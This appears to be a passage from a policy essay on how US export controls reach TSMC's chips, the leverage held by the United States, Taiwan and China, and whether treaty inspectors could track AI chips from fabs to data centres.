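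The United States now uses its rules for TSMC to gather information as well as to cut rivals off. Akimitsu borrows this distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A government that controls a central point in a network can deny rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") or learn from what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

### How US rules reach a company in Taiwan

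Most of TSMC's chips never pass through the United States on their way to customers in Asia. American export controls can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. It works as follows:

1. TSMC makes chips with American software and equipment.
2. US law can therefore treat those chips as direct products of American technology, even if TSMC makes them in Taiwan.
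3. The US government specifies which chips, customers and countries the rule covers.
4. For a covered sale, TSMC needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.
5. If TSMC sold the chips without a licence, the government could fine it or cut off its supply of American machines, parts and software.

The last step makes the rule effective in Taiwan. The United States would be reluctant to cut TSMC off completely, because that would also badly hurt Nvidia and Apple. But TSMC has little reason to risk a cutoff to serve a few Chinese customers.

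### From Huawei to all Chinese chip designers

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. TSMC kept supplying Huawei, because the rules then covered foreign-made chips only if American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to almost any chip meant for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping in September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took up the capacity, and its total revenue still grew by more than 30 percent in 2020.

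The US export controls of October 2022 applied to all of China, requiring a licence for any chip above a set level of performance, whoever had ordered it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits a year later, after it learned that some chips below them were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones.

A foundry can find it hard to tell whether a customer's chip is over the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the design, and that another company may do the packaging. One official warning sign was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could avoid it by ordering chips with 40 billion transistors each and having another company join two of them.

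Despite the controls, some TSMC-made chips reached Huawei through an intermediary. In January 2025 the US government added 16 organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List and gave foundries new duties to check their customers.

Under these duties, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The January 2025 version gave it three ways to overcome the presumption:

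- The designer is on a list of approved companies. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.
- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or another trusted country, has no Chinese parent company, and agrees to let the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

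BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows which node it is using and can ask the packaging company for the transistor count. For designers in the second group, the foundry must also send BIS a quarterly report of their names, products and quantities. Only a handful of foundries can make such chips, so BIS can learn about many designers through them.

Two American senators thought the controls were still too weak, and in June 2026 they asked the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

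A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. TSMC can no longer clear an affected Chinese design by checking its computing power. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. It will generally offer these customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

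One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the new rule. If so, the earlier controls were looser than the general ban that Baldoni and Di Luna describe. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

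The United States also uses its leverage to set conditions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip that TSMC makes, to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* requires the exporter to certify that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced products for American users. The US government has given American buyers some priority at fabs in Taiwan through this rule.

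### What Taiwan, TSMC and China can withhold

| Who | What they can withhold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Machines, software, licences, and arms for Taiwan | It needs TSMC's chips |
| Taiwan's government | Export permits and approval for plants abroad | It needs American arms and customers |
| TSMC | Wafers and packaging during a shortage | It needs customers' trust |
| China | Gallium, rare earths and safe shipping | It needs Taiwanese chips, and others can build refineries |

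**Taiwan.** In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply either with strategic goods. Because the United States had already restricted both companies, this is weak evidence that Taiwan would use its chips as leverage for its own ends.

A dispute with South Africa is better evidence of Taiwan's leverage. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that companies would need permission to export chips there, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan suspended the plan two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. But South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan, so Taiwan risked little by making the threat. A similar threat against the United States could endanger Taiwan's supply of weapons.

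During a shortage, TSMC's power to decide who gets wafers matters more than its power to raise prices. If TSMC charged 10 percent more for AI accelerators, its customers would pay about $3.4 billion more a year, less than half a percent of the $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. If it made 10 percent fewer accelerators, AI developers would have to do without those chips.

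If TSMC used this power to punish a customer, it would damage the trust on which it built its business. That customer could not leave for about two years, but other customers might start designing chips for Samsung or Intel as a precaution. TSMC also can't offer a Chinese customer better access than American law allows.

China has tried to copy the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese export licence. It planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. It suspended the plan a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

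Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl index of 8,100 for rare-earth processing, the same as for advanced packaging. But for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have. Over several years, other countries could therefore weaken China's hold by building refineries, though a fab could run out of a material within months.

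China's military can put pressure on the whole supply at once by holding exercises near Taiwan or threatening a blockade. This is a much cruder tool than an export licence, which can stop one type of chip for one customer. A blockade would also stop the chips that Chinese factories need.

The United States has leverage over Taiwan as its main supplier of weapons and its largest export market, and it has already used the threat of tariffs to win promises of investment. It also controls whether TSMC can send American equipment to its fab in Nanjing, China. At the end of 2025 it replaced TSMC's standing permission to do so with a one-year licence.

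Taiwan has some leverage in return, because American AI developers would be badly hurt without its chips. Each fab and packaging plant that TSMC opens in Arizona reduces what Taiwan could withhold and gives the US government more direct authority over the company.

### Could inspectors track every new AI chip?

Some researchers want governments to use the same concentration to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. It would also require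 owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab through packaging to a declared data centre. If they could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The argument that this is possible has five premises:

1. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips.
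2. A few plants make nearly all of these chips.
3. Inspectors can count the chips there and follow them to data centres.
4. Nobody can build a comparable plant in secret.
5. The governments concerned will let inspectors in.

The first premise holds for now, but better training methods could weaken it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would need only about 370 chips three years from now. The draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips.

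The second premise is strong. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought only two or three fabs could run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs to monitor at fewer than 20. TSMC's new N3 fabs will raise the total, but it will stay far below the 700 or more nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

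For the third premise, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests keeping accounts of chips and machines, inspecting fabs and monitoring their exits. Inspectors could also test random samples of chips, for example to check that each has a required tracking device. If a share f of the chips lacks the device, the chance that a sample of n chips contains none of them is

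chance of missing the violation = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips lacked the device, a sample of 60 would miss the problem only about 5 percent of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding small violations, which could still matter. If fabs made 10 million accelerators as powerful as H100s in a year and inspectors lost track of 0.1 percent of them, 10,000 would be missing. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would take two years to reach the treaty's limit for a training run, so 10,000 could reach it in about 28 hours if they worked together equally well.

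Scher and colleagues compare the task with a 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of missile factories and could weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A smuggler could carry several AI processors in a bag, so inspectors would need accurate records inside the plant as well as guards at the gate.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) supports the fourth premise. It argues that a fab for the most advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. Inspectors could also count the EUV machines that ASML delivers.

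The fifth premise is the weakest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. Taiwan raises a particular difficulty, because China does not recognise it as a state but would want proof of what its fabs were making. Taiwan would have to let inspectors trusted by China into plants whose technology it protects with long prison sentences. The reports that foundries now send to BIS are a partial precedent, but they go only to the United States. China would be very unlikely to accept them as proof that the United States was complying with a treaty.

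### Old chips, Chinese chips and new fabs

Monitoring fabs does nothing about chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even if new ones far outnumbered them. Old chips wear out, so control over production would become more effective with time, but a treaty would still need a search for existing chips at the start.

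China's own production is a smaller problem if China signs the treaty and opens its fabs to inspectors. If it doesn't, inspectors at TSMC could not count the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. Export controls that cut Chinese designers off from TSMC make this problem worse, because the designers then have to order from Chinese fabs, which gives those fabs more money and experience. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips those fabs can make, so American leverage will last longer if the equipment controls hold, even if Chinese companies find ways around the limits on chips.

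New fabs in other countries would give inspectors more places to watch. Barnett calls the present concentration a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. At a minimum, he would restrict chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept future inspections. Samsung's fab in Texas and Rapidus's in Japan would probably qualify, since the United States would help lead the proposed treaty and Japan is its ally.

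### Safer supply against easier control

Spreading chip production reduces the harm from losing Taiwan's output, but it can make monitoring harder. Suppose each independent chipmaker has a 5 percent chance of hiding some of its output in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with three companies (1 − 0.95³) and 40 percent with ten.

For monitoring, the number of companies matters more than the number of plants. If TSMC ran ten fabs in three countries, inspectors could compare its records of wafers, masks and memory across all of them. They would need more staff than for one site but would not have to learn ten companies' accounting systems. A TSMC fab in Arizona or Japan therefore makes the supply safer without making monitoring much harder, at least while it shares records and parts with the fabs in Taiwan.

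Common ownership of the fabs gives less leverage once a site can run alone. At present, the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan could each stop most production of AI accelerators by withholding what its companies supply, which would make it hard for the United States to leave a treaty and keep producing. If Arizona had its own masks, packaging and research, and American plants made enough memory, the United States could lose Taiwan's supply and still have AI chips. It could also leave the treaty and keep making them for as long as its EUV machines worked, even if TSMC still owned every fab.
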